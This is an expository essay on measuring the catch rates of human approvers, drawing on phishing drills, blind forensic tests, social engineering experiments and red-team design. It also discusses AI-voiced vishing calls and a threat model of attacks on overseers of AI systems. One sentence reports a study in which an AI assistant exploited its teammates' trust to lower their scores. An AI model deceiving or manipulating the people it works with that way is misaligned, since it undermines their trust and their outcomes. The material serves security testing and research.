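The Houston Forensic Science Center, which examines evidence for the city's police, has run blind tests alongside declared ones since 2015. Its quality division prepares the samples and submits them as ordinary cases in fields such as toxicology, firearms and fingerprints. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2020) reports that the centre submitted 973 samples between 2015 and 2018, and that analysts recognised 51 of them as tests,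 about one in twenty. Analysts may have suspected others without saying so. Testers elsewhere should therefore ask staff to report suspicions as they arise, and should score those cases separately.

In *Blind testing in firearms* (2022), Neuman, Hundl and colleagues report the centre's results from 51 firearms cases. Examiners reached 570 conclusions, none of which was wrong, but where the correct answer was a definite match or exclusion, they called 40.3% of comparisons inconclusive. The researchers had expected many inconclusive answers because of the quality of the evidence, and declining to guess may well have been right. Approvers can similarly avoid errors by escalating every difficult request, so a test of a human gate should report escalations separately from refusals.

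The Houston results show that a laboratory can keep its tests secret, but not how much the secrecy changes performance. An older study, *Crisis in Drug Testing* (Hansen, Caudill and Boone, 1985), addresses that more directly. The researchers sent disguised urine samples to 13 laboratories that served methadone clinics, whose error rates on samples containing amphetamines ranged from 19% to 100%. They concluded that laboratories took more care with samples they knew to be tests than with routine ones.

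Phishing researchers face the same difficulty. *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load* warns that participants become more suspicious when they are told the purpose of an experiment or tested in a laboratory. The study's participants also had unlimited time and saw as many phishing emails as genuine ones. All these conditions would tend to raise the catch rate.

### Errors planted in manuscripts

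People who know they are in a study sometimes miss most errors, even when errors are plentiful. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, Schroter and colleagues (2008) sent three manuscripts in turn to each of 607 referees of the medical journal BMJ. They had added nine major and five minor errors of method to each manuscript. The referees found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first manuscript, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or roughly 30%. Training between manuscripts made little difference.

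Neither rarity nor ignorance of the study easily explains such a low figure. The errors may have been hard to find, or the referees may not have spent long looking. A referee may also stop listing errors after finding one that justifies rejection. Referees who recommended rejection did find more errors. Over 60% of them reported that the allocation of patients to treatments was biased, compared with under 40% of the others. The relevant result for a gate is whether the manuscript gets through, which an average count of errors can't measure. Likewise, if an approver stops a test request that contains several dangers, the tester should count one catch, however many dangers the approver names.

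### How often to plant a test

A tester wants many planted requests, because a handful gives a very imprecise estimate of the catch rate. But every planted request the approver notices makes dangerous requests seem more common. If the payments team has 20 developers and each gets one planted request per quarter, the team faces about 100 dangerous requests a year instead of about 20.

Suppose that each doubling of the base rate adds six percentage points to the catch rate. The figure is invented, but the Airport Scanner data and Sawyer and Hancock's experiment suggest a logarithmic pattern like this. With 80 tests a year, a team that would normally catch 30% will catch about 44% once the developers are used to the new rate, and the margin of error will be 11 points. With 1,000 tests a year, the margin shrinks to three points, but the catch rate rises to about 64%, more than twice the 30% the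 tester is trying to measure.

Testing many approvers once each, as Anthropic did, is the best way to keep earlier tests from affecting the results, but a precise result then requires hundreds of people. A smaller organisation can test its developers repeatedly and report the results of their first tests separately. If they do much better on their fourth test than on their first, the testing itself may be making them more vigilant.

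Testers can also keep the base rate low by spreading the tests over a long period, as Evans and colleagues did with one or two cases a week. This works for mammograms, which change slowly. A coding agent may get a new model or a new prompt display several times in nine months, so the result would be an average over versions no longer in use. A claim that lasts only a month, like the one Hsu and colleagues propose, leaves too little time for this approach.

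The tester can instead plant dangerous requests at several rates and extrapolate downwards. Suppose they make up 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 4% of all requests in four different groups, and the catch rates are 64%, 70%, 76% and 82%. The catch rate falls 6 points each time the planting rate halves, and continuing that pattern down to the payments team's normal rate of 0.01% gives a catch rate of 30%. But even with 340 planted requests in each group, or 1,360 in total, the margin of error on that estimate is 15 points either way. That margin also assumes the pattern holds down to a rate fifty times lower than any the tester tried. Varying the rate is more useful for finding out whether it matters. If the catch rate is much the same at 0.5% and 4%, the tester has some reason to worry less about planting often.

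Keeping quiet about the tests until the end should also reduce the distortion. An approver who misses a planted request and isn't told has no reason to think dangerous requests have become more common. But the approver also loses the chance to learn from the miss, which is a drawback if the organisation wants the tests to train people too.

An organisation could also maintain the extra vigilance by planting fake threats permanently, as airports do with Threat Image Projection. The gate then keeps its higher catch rate for as long as the planting continues, at least for threats that resemble the planted ones. Approvers have to keep spending time on fake threats, and someone has to keep inventing new ones. If the organisation stops planting them to save money, it can no longer rely on the catch rate it measured.

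## What phishing drills measure

Many organisations already plant fake threats by sending their staff fake phishing emails month after month. Four recent studies of these drills each cover more than 12,000 employees. Managers usually judge a drill by its click rate, the share of recipients who click the link in the email. This is a kind of miss rate, but it depends heavily on which email the organisation sent, and it doesn't account for the mail filter or for colleagues who raise the alarm.

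### From lure to feedback

A drill starts with a lure email, often a template from a training company's library, such as a notice about a new holiday policy. Its link leads to a harmless page that records the visit. Before sending the email, the organisation exempts it from the mail filter, which might otherwise quarantine it or open the link to inspect it. Staff receive it during normal work, ideally at different times so that they can't warn one another. Anyone who falls for it usually goes straight to a page that explains the mistake, a practice known as embedded training.

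*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) studied drills at a large company where 14,733 employees each received eight fake emails over 15 months. The company recorded who clicked, who then did something dangerous, such as entering a password, and who reported the email with a button in the mail program. Staff clicked on 5.7% of the emails, took the dangerous step on 4.1% and reported 9.4%. The company didn't store the passwords or check whether they were real, so a few people may have deliberately entered fake ones.

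The miss rate here is 5.7% for a page that infects the computer, which needs only a click, and 4.1% for a page that steals passwords, which works only if the person enters one. A test of a help desk should likewise record whether each worker only confirmed that an account exists, reset its password, or also changed the phone number that receives the security codes.

Most drills are component tests, because their emails are exempt from the filter that a real phishing email has to get past before anyone can click on it. At UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre, one group's exemption was set up incorrectly in each of two months, and Microsoft's filter quarantined nearly all of that group's drill emails (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*). In an end-to-end test, these emails would have counted as catches, though no employee had done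 anything.

The accident suggests that drills often test people on emails they would never have seen. It doesn't show that the filter stops nearly all real phishing, because filters may recognise a stock template more easily than a new attack. The emails that do get past the filter may be harder to spot, or they may just be newer. To find out, a tester can send each lure to a few spare mailboxes without the exemption and report the click rate separately for the lures that arrive. A planted permission prompt can skip safeguards in the same way. If the tester changes only the text on the screen, no command filter can block the dangerous command. Testers should list the safeguards that a planted request skips and run some tests with them on.

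### How the lure sets the score

Ho and colleagues analysed eight monthly drills that UC San Diego Health ran in 2023, covering 19,789 employees and ten lures. The organisation had randomly assigned the employees to five groups. After clicking a lure, four groups saw different kinds of training page, and the fifth, the control group, saw only an error message. Within each group, different people received the lures in different orders.

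| Lure | Recipients who clicked |
|---|---|
| Reset your Outlook account | 1.8% |
| Open enrolment for staff benefits | 7.6% |
| Document to review in DocuSign | 9.6% |
| New building evacuation plan | 10.3% |
| Speeding ticket | 18.6% |
| New dress code | 27.7% |
| New vacation and sick-leave policy | 30.8% |

Suppose a hospital sends the vacation-policy email in spring and the open-enrolment email in autumn. Its click rate falls from 30.8% to 7.6%, which looks like a fourfold improvement even if nobody has learned anything. The manager might not attribute the drop to the change of email, since both emails claim to come from human resources and concern staff benefits. The drop of 23 percentage points is much larger than the average effect of training, which lowered the click rate by 1.7 points across the ten lures. Training made almost no difference to the most successful lure, the vacation-policy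 email, which 31.0% of the control group and 30.8% of the training groups clicked on.

The hospital could avoid this mistake by using the same set of lures in both seasons and sending each one to a random group of staff. Players of the browser game also caught some dangerous commands in permission prompts far more often than others, so anyone testing a gate before and after a change should draw the dangerous requests for both tests at random from one set.

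Another striking figure from the study is that 56% of employees clicked at least once in eight months. It sounds as though most of the staff are gullible, but a modest click rate produces a figure like this if the drills go on long enough. Employees received about 7.5 emails each and clicked on 12.7% of them. If every email had the same independent chance of success, the share of people who clicked at least once would be

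$$1-(1-0.127)^{7.5}\approx 64\%$$

If everyone were equally likely to click, 64% of staff would fail at least one of eight drills, and 96% would fail at least one of 24. The true figure for eight drills is below 64% because some people clicked repeatedly while others rarely did. Equal likelihood would also mean that about 1% of staff failed four or more drills, but 3.5% did. Even so, a clean record is weak evidence of safety, since hundreds of people avoided seven fake emails and fell for the eighth.

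A report that "half our approvers have failed a test" means little without the number of tests each one took. The failure rate per test is better for comparing teams or periods. The share who have ever failed is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying until someone gives in.

### Clicks that nobody made

Drill software can record a click that no person made, because security programs open links to check them. During two early months of the San Diego study, a setting that should have prevented this was wrong for some of the emails, so Ho and colleagues deleted every click that came from Microsoft's network. They also removed accounts that could never have produced a click, such as shared service accounts and those of departed staff or people who had not logged in to their email during the study. They left out the groups whose emails the filter had quarantined.

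These errors can be large, and they can raise or lower the measured click rate. If a drill goes to 1,000 accounts, of which 200 are unused, and 80 people click, the true rate among active users is 10%, but the raw rate is 8%. If a scanner also opens the link in 50 other emails, the raw rate rises to 13%.

Permission prompts have similar problems. If a developer once clicked "don't ask again", the software may approve a planted command before the developer sees it, much as an email scanner clicks a link. A prompt that appears after the developer has gone home is like an email sent to an unused account. Testers should decide in advance which of these cases to exclude and publish how many they removed. These exclusions are appropriate in a component test of the person, but an end-to-end test should count a command that a permissive rule let through as a miss.

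### Rating a lure before sending it

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has developed a way to rate how hard a phishing email is to detect. The *NIST Phish Scale User Guide* (Dawkins and Jacobs, 2023) sets out the procedure in two parts. The rater first counts cues, which are features that might give the email away, such as spelling mistakes, a disguised link or a generic greeting. The guide lists 23 kinds of cue, and the rater counts every instance, so five spelling mistakes count as five cues.

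The second part is premise alignment, or how well the story fits the recipients' work. The rater scores each of five elements 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. The first four make the email more convincing. They measure how far it imitates a workplace process, is relevant to the recipients' jobs, matches current events, and makes people worry about what happens if they don't click. The fifth is how much training or warning staff have had about similar emails, and the rater subtracts it from the sum of the others. A total of 10 or less is weak alignment, 11 to 17 is medium, and 18 or more is strong. The two parts together give the email's difficulty.

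| Cues in the email | Weak alignment | Medium alignment | Strong alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few (1–8) | Moderate | Very difficult | Very difficult |
| Some (9–14) | Moderate to least difficult | Moderate | Very difficult |
| Many (15 or more) | Least difficult | Moderate | Moderate |

For example, a fake vacation policy with six cues might score 8 for process, 8 for relevance, 4 for timing and 2 for consequences, minus 4 for earlier training. The total is 18, so the email is rated very difficult to detect. A recent warning about fake messages from human resources might raise the training deduction to 8 and lower the total to 14. The email would still be rated very difficult because it has so few cues.

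Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, tested the scale on 12,511 employees of a US financial technology firm. Each employee received one of 19 fake emails, which the firm's own security staff had rated. Recipients clicked on 7.0% of the easy emails, 8.7% of the medium ones and 15.0% of the hard ones. The ratings matched the order of the click rates, but the rate only doubled from easiest to hardest, whereas click rates for the ten San Diego lures differed by a factor of 17. That comparison is rough because the firms and the emails were different. Still, two lures with the same rating could easily have very different click rates, so the rating is not a sound basis for correcting a score.

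Phishing emails can be graded for difficulty by counting the visible signs of danger and judging how naturally the message fits the recipient's work. These grades are most useful for choosing a mixture of lures and keeping it constant from drill to drill. Rozema and Davis warn that a company with a target click rate of about 2% may be able to reach it by sending easy emails. Planted permission prompts could be graded in the same way, by counting the visible signs of danger and judging how naturally the command fits the developer's task.

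### Why studies of training disagree

The firm also tested two kinds of training, lectures with a quiz and the same lectures followed by interactive exercises. Of the trained employees, 10.5% clicked, compared with 9.8% of the untrained control group. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.45), and Rozema and Davis conclude that the training was ineffective. But the control group had only 462 people, because the firm had to train nearly everyone to comply with regulations. The results are compatible with anything from a reduction of about 2 percentage points in the click rate to an increase of 3.5. The 1.7-point benefit in San Diego falls within that range, so the two studies don't conflict.

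Training may also have helped against the hardest emails. The gap between hard and easy lures was about nine points smaller for trained staff than for the control group. Rozema and Davis describe this interaction as not significant, although its p-value of 0.014 is below the usual threshold of 0.05. The control group had so few people at each level of difficulty that the result needs to be tested again before anyone relies on it.

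The San Diego benefit is more certain because the groups were large and randomly assigned. Ho and colleagues estimate that training cut the odds of failure by 9.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 14%. This is the effect of *offering* training, since only people who clicked saw a training page. Over half of the visits lasted ten seconds or less, and staff completed only 24% of the sessions. If 30% of the trained groups had seen a page by the time a typical email arrived, an average benefit of 1.7 percentage points would mean a benefit of nearly six points for those who had seen one. The 30% is a guess, but the example shows how training could help the people who see it and still have little average effect across a workforce.

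People who completed an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of failing a later drill than people who saw one and didn't finish it. Those who finished may simply be more careful people. Ho and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole difference, because people who finished a page of plain advice showed no such benefit. Only an experiment that got more people to finish the lesson could settle the question.

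Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, report a much better result from compulsory training. They studied more than 1,300 employees at 20 companies owned by one European group. Anyone who fell for a fake email had to take a short course before returning to work, and the rate of successful attacks halved within six months. But the study had no untrained comparison group, and individual lures succeeded with anywhere from 0% to 36% of recipients, so a change in the mix of lures could have produced much of the improvement. A general awareness session that the companies held in June may also have contributed. The drills and training may still have caused part of the drop, since these employees were tested nearly every month and could not skip the course.

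In the 15-month study by Lain and colleagues, the training seemed to do harm. The half of the staff who were sent to a voluntary training page after a mistake took 2,730 dangerous actions, compared with 2,155 in the other half. The page may have falsely reassured them. In a survey afterwards, 43% of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe, but only 151 people completed the survey, so this explanation is tentative.

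A later experiment suggests the reminder matters more than the lesson. Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, randomly divided 4,554 employees into nine groups and sent them three fake emails over six weeks. After a mistake, some saw a training page, some got an email warning that another failure would mean compulsory training, and the control group received nothing. The table shows how many of those who entered their details at least once did so again.

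| Response to a mistake | People who failed at least once | Failed exactly twice | Failed all three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 127 | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| Training page | 151 | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Warning email | 136 | 14.0% | 1.5% |

The warning email, which contained no advice on spotting phishing, worked about as well as the training page. It also reduced repeated clicks, which the training page did not. In interviews, most people who had failed repeatedly said they hadn't read the training material but valued the periodic reminder. But the numbers are small, since only about ten people in the control group and one in the training group failed all three times. The warning also contained a threat and went to the person's manager, so the experiment can't show whether people responded to the reminder or to fear of the consequences. That fear and the effect of drills on trust are also drawbacks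 of testing.

Timing may partly explain why the two studies disagree. In the six-week experiment, people got another email within weeks of a mistake, when the reminder was still fresh. The earlier study spread eight emails over 15 months, which left more time to forget. A company that retests its approvers two weeks after a briefing may therefore be measuring a temporary effect, and should test again months later.

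Changing the display had a much larger effect than any training that was tested against a proper control group. In the 15-month study, the third of the staff who saw a short warning above each drill email took 998 dangerous actions, the third who saw a detailed warning took 893, and the third who saw none took 2,994. Either warning therefore cut the number by about two thirds. But the company put the warnings only on drill emails, and some staff may have learned that a warning meant a test. To find out how well the warnings would work in practice, the company would also have to put them on legitimate but suspicious-looking emails, and count how many of those emails staff ignored or reported.

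Few organisations can measure a small training effect themselves. If each person receives one email, an organisation needs about 5,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the click rate from 12% to 10.3%. A smaller organisation would do better to rely on the published experiments to estimate the effect of training, and to use its own tests to look for large differences, such as those between two designs of an approval screen.

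### Cause and effect in drill logs

Organisations that have run drills for years have detailed logs but usually no control group. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) tried to infer cause and effect from such a log. It covered 17 drills and 19,341 staff at a US university, where everyone who clicked saw a training page. People who had clicked in one drill clicked in the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for everyone else. Taken at face value, this gap suggests that clicking and then being trained made people more likely to click again.

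Stable differences between people could produce the same pattern. Suppose 15% of staff always have a 35% chance of clicking and the rest always have an 8% chance. A higher proportion of those who clicked last time will be from the susceptible group, so about 20% of them will click again, compared with 11% of the others, even though nobody's behaviour has changed. Past clicks also affect both who gets training and who is likely to click next, so the trained and untrained have different click histories.

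Hydari and colleagues used a separate correction for each problem. To account for people's different histories, they estimated each person's chance of clicking from past behaviour and gave more weight to outcomes that this behaviour made unlikely, which made clickers and non-clickers more comparable. To account for stable differences between people, they added information such as whether the person had clicked in their first drill. With no correction, a click appeared to raise the chance of clicking next time by 11.6 percentage points. Correcting only for stable differences reduced the estimate to 1.4 points, and applying both corrections gave 7.1.

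The study's plausible range for the effect is wide, from 1.4 to 7.1 points. Its conclusion that most repeated clicking reflects who people are depends on the lower figure. If the true effect is 7.1 points, stable differences and past behaviour account for only about 40% of the original 11.6. Because every click led to a training page, the method estimates the combined effect of clicking and seeing the page, and can't show whether the page was better than no page.

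The effect grew from 4 points when the next email shared no tactics with the previous one to 11 points when both used all the same tactics. It almost disappeared when the training page both appealed to emotion and explained how to report phishing. But each page accompanied only one drill, so something else about those drills may have been responsible.

For other gates, this means a list of approvers who failed last time will mostly contain people who were already more likely to fail, along with some who were unlucky. If a manager retrains them and they improve, some of the improvement would have happened anyway. Choosing at random which of them to retrain first would show the effect of retraining much more clearly than correcting the log afterwards.

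### Why the first report can matter more

In a real attack, one alert employee can protect the others. If someone reports a phishing email, the security team can delete it from every inbox and block the website. A drill normally leaves the email in place, so its click rate does not reflect this protection.

Suppose two companies each receive the same phishing email, sent to 1,000 people. At the first, 5% would click and nobody reports the email, so there are 50 clicks. At the second, 10% would click, but someone reports the email after five minutes and the security team removes it ten minutes later. If a fifth of those who would click have done so by then, there are 20 clicks. A drill that left the email in place and counted only clicks would rank the first company higher.

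In the 15-month study, about 10% of reports arrived within five minutes of delivery and 30–40% within half an hour. If people report independently, these figures and the average reporting rate of 9.4% give the chance of an early warning.

| People who receive the email | At least one report within 5 minutes | At least one report within 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 28% |
| 100 | 61% | 96% |
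| 1,000 | Over 99% | Over 99% |

Staff reports are therefore a good defence against mass phishing but a poor one against an attack on a few chosen people. Reporting rates also vary by type of job. People who used computers throughout the working day reported 22% of the drill emails, while those who mostly used one specialised program reported 7.6%.

Staff also kept reporting suspicious emails for the whole 15 months. Lain and colleagues found that staff reports from the last five months would have revealed 252 large real phishing campaigns soon after they began. In the later experiment, the company offered a prize of chocolates for correct reports, but this made no measurable difference.

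Reports also provide some evidence about false alarms, which drills otherwise lack because every drill email is fake. Of 7,191 reported emails that were not part of the drill, about half were harmless, a third were spam, and 18% were malicious. Lain and colleagues give a higher accuracy of 68%, but that figure appears to include the drill emails, which made up most of the reports. The errors created little work at this company because software sorted the reports and left people only about 1.5 a day to check. Someone testing another oversight system should calculate the accuracy of escalations from real requests alone, since including planted ones inflates it.

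If an attacker needs only one victim, even a fast report is too late once someone has clicked. Rozema and Davis therefore checked whether the first report came before the first click. Of the 17 emails that drew both a report and a click, nine were reported first, typically by about half an hour, so the security team would have had to respond quickly. A scanner that opens a single link seconds after delivery can make a success look like a failure, so testers who use this measure need to remove automated clicks even more carefully than those who report an average.

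Reporting also matters when several approvers face the same attack. If a malicious package reaches 50 developers, one who refuses the command can protect the other 49 only by also telling the security team. Likewise, a caller turned away by one help-desk worker can call back and try another. Testers should therefore send the same test request to several people, record when someone first reports it, and check whether anyone acts on the warning before the next person has to decide.

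## Red teams that target the approver

A phishing drill sends the same email however people respond. A real attacker who is refused can change the story, try a different worker, or use what the first worker let slip to sound more convincing to the second. A red team, a group authorised to attack a system to find its weaknesses, can adapt in the same way, so it can find dangers that nobody thought to include in a fixed set of planted tests. For example, it might discover that a help desk questions callers carefully but resets passwords for anyone who asks through the chat window.

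A successful attack shows that there is a way past the approver, but not how often it would work. Suppose a red team phones help-desk workers, changing its story after each refusal, and stops when the 20th worker resets the password. The 5% success rate means very little, because the team tried the final story on only one worker. That story might fool most of the others or none of them.

To measure how often a successful approach works, the team can write it down, stop changing it, and try it on workers who have not heard it before. The attack then becomes a planted test with a catch rate. The team needs new workers because choosing the best of several approaches exaggerates how well it works. If a team tries ten stories on ten workers each, and every story really works 30% of the time, the most successful one will fool about 53% of its workers on average.

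### Mapping the targets

A red team that thinks only about persuasion will overlook other ways to defeat an approver. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) gives a broader list of attacks on people who oversee AI systems. It treats oversight as a computer application, with a data-flow diagram that shows who sends what to whom. The overseer receives operating data from the AI system and can intervene, for example by shutting the system down. Oversight software processes the data and helps the overseer interpret it. Users send the overseer reports, managers send instructions, and an outside advisory board sends guidelines. An attacker could try to forge, alter or block any of these flows.

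The diagram also marks five boundaries between parties with different powers, such as the one between the AI system and the overseer. Ditz and colleagues then look for threats using STRIDE, a software security checklist. Its letters stand for spoofing (using a false identity), tampering (altering data or software), repudiation (doing something forbidden that nobody can trace), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining unauthorized powers).

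They apply the model to an eye clinic where an AI system suggests diagnoses from retinal scans and a doctor decides whether to accept them. The table adapts their threats to four targets and adds a safe way to test each one.

| Target | Example of an attack | STRIDE category | Safe test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The approver | An email that seems to come from IT support asks the doctor for a remote-access password | Spoofing | Send a similar email and record only whether the doctor enters something |
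| The display | An intruder alters the software that selects which part of a scan the doctor sees | Tampering | Show altered displays of old scans to doctors who have agreed to take part |
| The communication channel | An attack on the network leaves the scanner working but cuts off the oversight software | Denial of service | Disconnect a training machine and see whether staff still accept its diagnoses |
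| The approver's incentives | Someone bribes the doctor to approve a false result | Repudiation | Check whether one person could approve a result and erase the record |

Only the first of these tests requires deception. The second and third could reveal faults that more suspicion would not fix, since a doctor who sees the wrong part of the scan may approve a wrong diagnosis however careful they are. Incentives can also fail without a bribe. Ditz and colleagues note that poor working conditions can erode an overseer's motivation and attention, so a red team should ask what the overseer stands to lose by refusing.

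The model lists possible threats, but Ditz and colleagues did not attack a working system. They leave practitioners to rate each threat by how easy it is to carry out and how much damage it could do. For a help desk, the attack on the approver would rank high on both, as in the Clorox case, where the caller allegedly got passwords just by asking for them.

### Strangers at the door and on the phone

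In an experiment published in 2015, researchers at the University of Twente in the Netherlands measured how often such requests succeed. Following a script, 31 people visited the offices of 118 employees who did not know about the test and asked them to hand over their office keys. The researchers had warned a randomly chosen half of the employees about this kind of deception. Of the employees without a warning, 62.5% gave up their keys, compared with 37.0% of those who had been warned. The difference is large, though the data are compatible with anything from about 8 to 43 percentage points. Half of the visitors also used a show of authority, which had no significant effect.

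The group then tested a telephone scam and how long a warning against it stays effective. In *Telephone-based social engineering attacks* (2016), Bullée, Montoya and colleagues had four students phone 48 academic staff, claim that the staff's computers were sending out spam, and ask them to download and run a program that would supposedly solve the problem. Some departments had received a leaflet about scams and a card holder printed with a reminder one or two weeks before the call.

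| Warning | Ran the program | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None, or none remembered | 12 of 26 | 46% |
| One week earlier | 1 of 11 | 9% |
| Two weeks earlier | 6 of 11 | 55% |

The warning appeared to work well for a week and to stop working by the second, but the groups were very small. Bullée and colleagues report that the one-week group differed significantly from each of the others, whereas an exact test, which suits small numbers better, gives p-values of about 0.06 for both comparisons.

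They also counted anyone who could not remember the warning as unwarned. They had sent the leaflet to about two thirds of the 48 staff, or about 32 people, but only 22 ended up in the warned groups. The people who forgot it were probably those it had influenced least, so counting them as unwarned makes the warning look more effective than it was. This can't explain the difference between the one-week and two-week groups, because everyone in both groups remembered the warning.

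Bullée's later summary of his experiments, CREST's *Psychological manipulation*, confirms that the benefit for both the keys and the software disappeared as the delay grew. The effects of more thorough training may last longer. In *An investigation of phishing awareness and education over time*, a study of 409 employees, people were still better at recognising phishing emails four months after a training programme, but not after six. A red team should therefore record when staff last had a warning.

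### What warnings change

Bullee and Junger (2020), in *How effective are social engineering interventions?*, combined 37 results from 19 experiments with 23,146 people in total. Some interventions were highly effective and others had no effect. Intensive interventions did better than light ones, and narrowly focused ones did better than broad ones. This suggests that help desk staff would benefit more from practising how to handle a caller who can't prove their identity than from a general talk about cybercrime.

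A red team should score what people do, because a worker who has learned the right answer for a quiz may not act on it when someone is waiting on the line. Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg (2024), in *Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users*, analysed 69 studies and found that training improved outcomes such as knowledge and attitudes by about 1.02 standard deviations. The estimate for behaviour was 0.36, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.80. That interval includes a substantial benefit as well as no effect, so it doesn't support their conclusion that current training is clearly unable to change behaviour.

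### Ten versions of the same call

Telephone scams, like phishing emails, vary greatly in how well they work. For *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams*, Tu, Doupé and colleagues (2019) phoned 3,000 staff at Arizona State University with ten versions of a recorded message, each played to 300 people. The message asked people to press 1 to continue and then enter the last four digits of their Social Security number. To protect them, the software recorded only that they had pressed a key, not which one.

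In total, 256 people continued and 148 entered something. After learning that the call was part of a study, 37 said it had not convinced them. That leaves 111 people, or 3.7% of the 3,000, whom the call may have tricked. The rate ranged from 0.3% to 10.3% across versions of the call. Calls about pay that claimed to come from the university may have tricked 39 of 600 people, while similar calls that claimed to come from the tax authority may have tricked 3 of 600. The calls also came from different area codes, so the claimed source may not explain the whole difference.

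Most of the calls reached voicemail, so the 3.7% figure can make staff look harder to fool than they are. Among people who pressed 1 to continue, 58% went on to enter digits. The 3.7% is more relevant to an attacker deciding whether to phone 3,000 people, and the 58% to an employer who wants to know what happens once someone is listening. An exercise that reports only one of these figures could overstate or understate the risk.

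### Callers with artificial voices

AI lets an attacker hold many live conversations at once, adapting each one to what the target says. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) tested this for vishing, or phishing by voice, with 240 people who had agreed to take part in research involving deception. Each participant played a secretary at an invented company and received three AI-voiced calls. One caller tried to get secret information, and the other two made harmless requests.

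The AI callers obtained the secret from 124 participants, or 52%. They got the chief executive's direct phone number in 49 of 80 cases, the secretary's Social Security number in 40 of 80, and a password in 35 of 80. The details were fictitious, so participants had less reason to protect them than they would at work. But the technology is now about three years old, and participants complained of delays and interruptions that a newer system might avoid.

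The researchers gave four successive groups of 60 people increasingly strong instructions to protect information. The number who disclosed the secret fell from 46 in the first group to 20 in the last. But some people in the later groups also refused to give public information to harmless callers. The instructions therefore made at least some participants more suspicious of everyone. Without a count of these refusals, nobody can tell whether participants also got better at recognising the dangerous call.

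Recognising a machine did not reliably protect people either. When the researchers revealed that the callers were AI systems, 82% of participants said they had realised this immediately or after a few exchanges. At least a third of all participants must therefore have recognised an AI caller and still disclosed the secret. Disclosing it to an AI is understandable, because a legitimate company might also use an AI caller. A help desk needs to check that a caller is entitled to the password, whether or not the caller is human.

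Of the 116 attacks that failed, 61 failed because the participant refused and 48 because the participant postponed the request, for example by suggesting a transfer to a colleague or an email to the company's general address. Three participants gave false information, and software faults caused the other four failures. A red team should leave software failures out of the catch rate, since the approver did nothing to stop those attacks. Postponing the request is often the best response, because it gives the worker time to think. Harris, Derakhshan and Carlsson argue that telephone attacks can work better than email partly because a live conversation presses people to answer quickly.

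Evidence on AI-written email is harder to use. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of research, cites a click rate of 46.67% for phishing emails written by AI agents and describes it as much higher than the rate for traditional phishing. But click rates depend heavily on the lure, as they did in the San Diego drills, so a comparison means little unless both kinds of email use similar lures and go to similar people.

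An attacker may also be the AI system that the approver is supposed to oversee. In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) found that an AI assistant that adapted to its teammates' trust could lower the scores of three-person teams in a trivia game.

### Tests on staff who don't know

Red teams often have to deceive people who, unlike role-play volunteers, never agreed to take part. Dimkov, van Cleeff and colleagues warn in *Two methodologies for physical penetration testing using social engineering* (2010) that careless tests can upset employees, violate their privacy, damage their trust in the organisation and lead to lawsuits. They developed two methods that reduce the harm and validated them over two years of tests.

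In both methods, the tester tries to get hold of a marked object, such as a laptop, without being caught. A security officer runs the exercise and decides beforehand where the tester may go, which company procedures they may exploit, and whether they may force a door or deceive people. In the first method, the custodian, who is responsible for the object, knows about the test and monitors it, but the other employees do not know. This suits a test of the building's security or of the staff around the custodian. In the second method, the custodian does not know either, so the exercise can also test how well they guard the object, but it involves deceiving the person with the most to lose.

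Dimkov later used a version of the second method at his own university. According to *Stealing for science* (2012), he lent laptops to thirty randomly chosen staff members, supposedly for a user survey, and then asked students to steal them. Because the laptops were his, nobody lost their own computer. The students took thirty laptops, so there were ways past the locks and the staff. Estimating how often theft succeeds would also require counting the failed attempts.

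*Don't include social engineering in penetration tests* (2017) argues that social engineering tests are risky, often involve inappropriate behaviour, and tend not to produce useful results. The last objection is persuasive when a test would only show whether anyone can be fooled, because someone almost certainly can. A test is easier to justify if its result could change a decision, such as whether to let help-desk workers reset passwords without a second person's approval.

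### Designing the exercise

Suppose a company wants to know how often its help desk would reset a password for an impostor. A red team could spend a week trying different approaches, then measure how often the most successful one works by using it unchanged in 60 calls to workers the team has not yet contacted.

The scope should list the accounts the red team may target. The best ones are working accounts created for the exercise, with realistic names and job titles but no access to anything important. Each needs a custodian who can undo a reset immediately. The scope should also list the channels the team may use, because an attacker who fails by phone may try chat, email or the front desk.

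The company then has to decide which cover stories to permit. In *Refining the PoinTER human firewall pentesting*, Archibald and Renaud (2019) collected techniques from researchers, hackers and official guidance, and removed those that broke a list of ethical principles. Claiming to have lost a phone just before a meeting would probably be acceptable. Threatening to have the worker fired or inventing a dying relative would not be, even though a criminal might do either. The report should list the excluded stories, since the exercise doesn't test how workers would respond to them.

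A company can also compare pretexts on volunteers before trying them on its staff. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), 180 consenting workers rated how convincing simulated phishing messages were and said whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the message or report it. Stated intentions are a poor estimate of a catch rate, but they may be enough to rule out a pretext that nobody believes.

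The result also depends on what the attackers know and how long they have. *Towards a Social Engineering Test Framework* recommends testing both with and without inside information. One team might start with only the company's website, while another also gets the staff directory and the help desk's written procedure. If only the second team succeeds, the gate depends on keeping those documents secret and could fail after a leak. Both teams should have the same budget, such as three days and 30 calls, and record how much of it they had used when they first got through. They should report "no success in 30 calls" rather than "the help desk resisted our attack" so that another team can try to beat the result.

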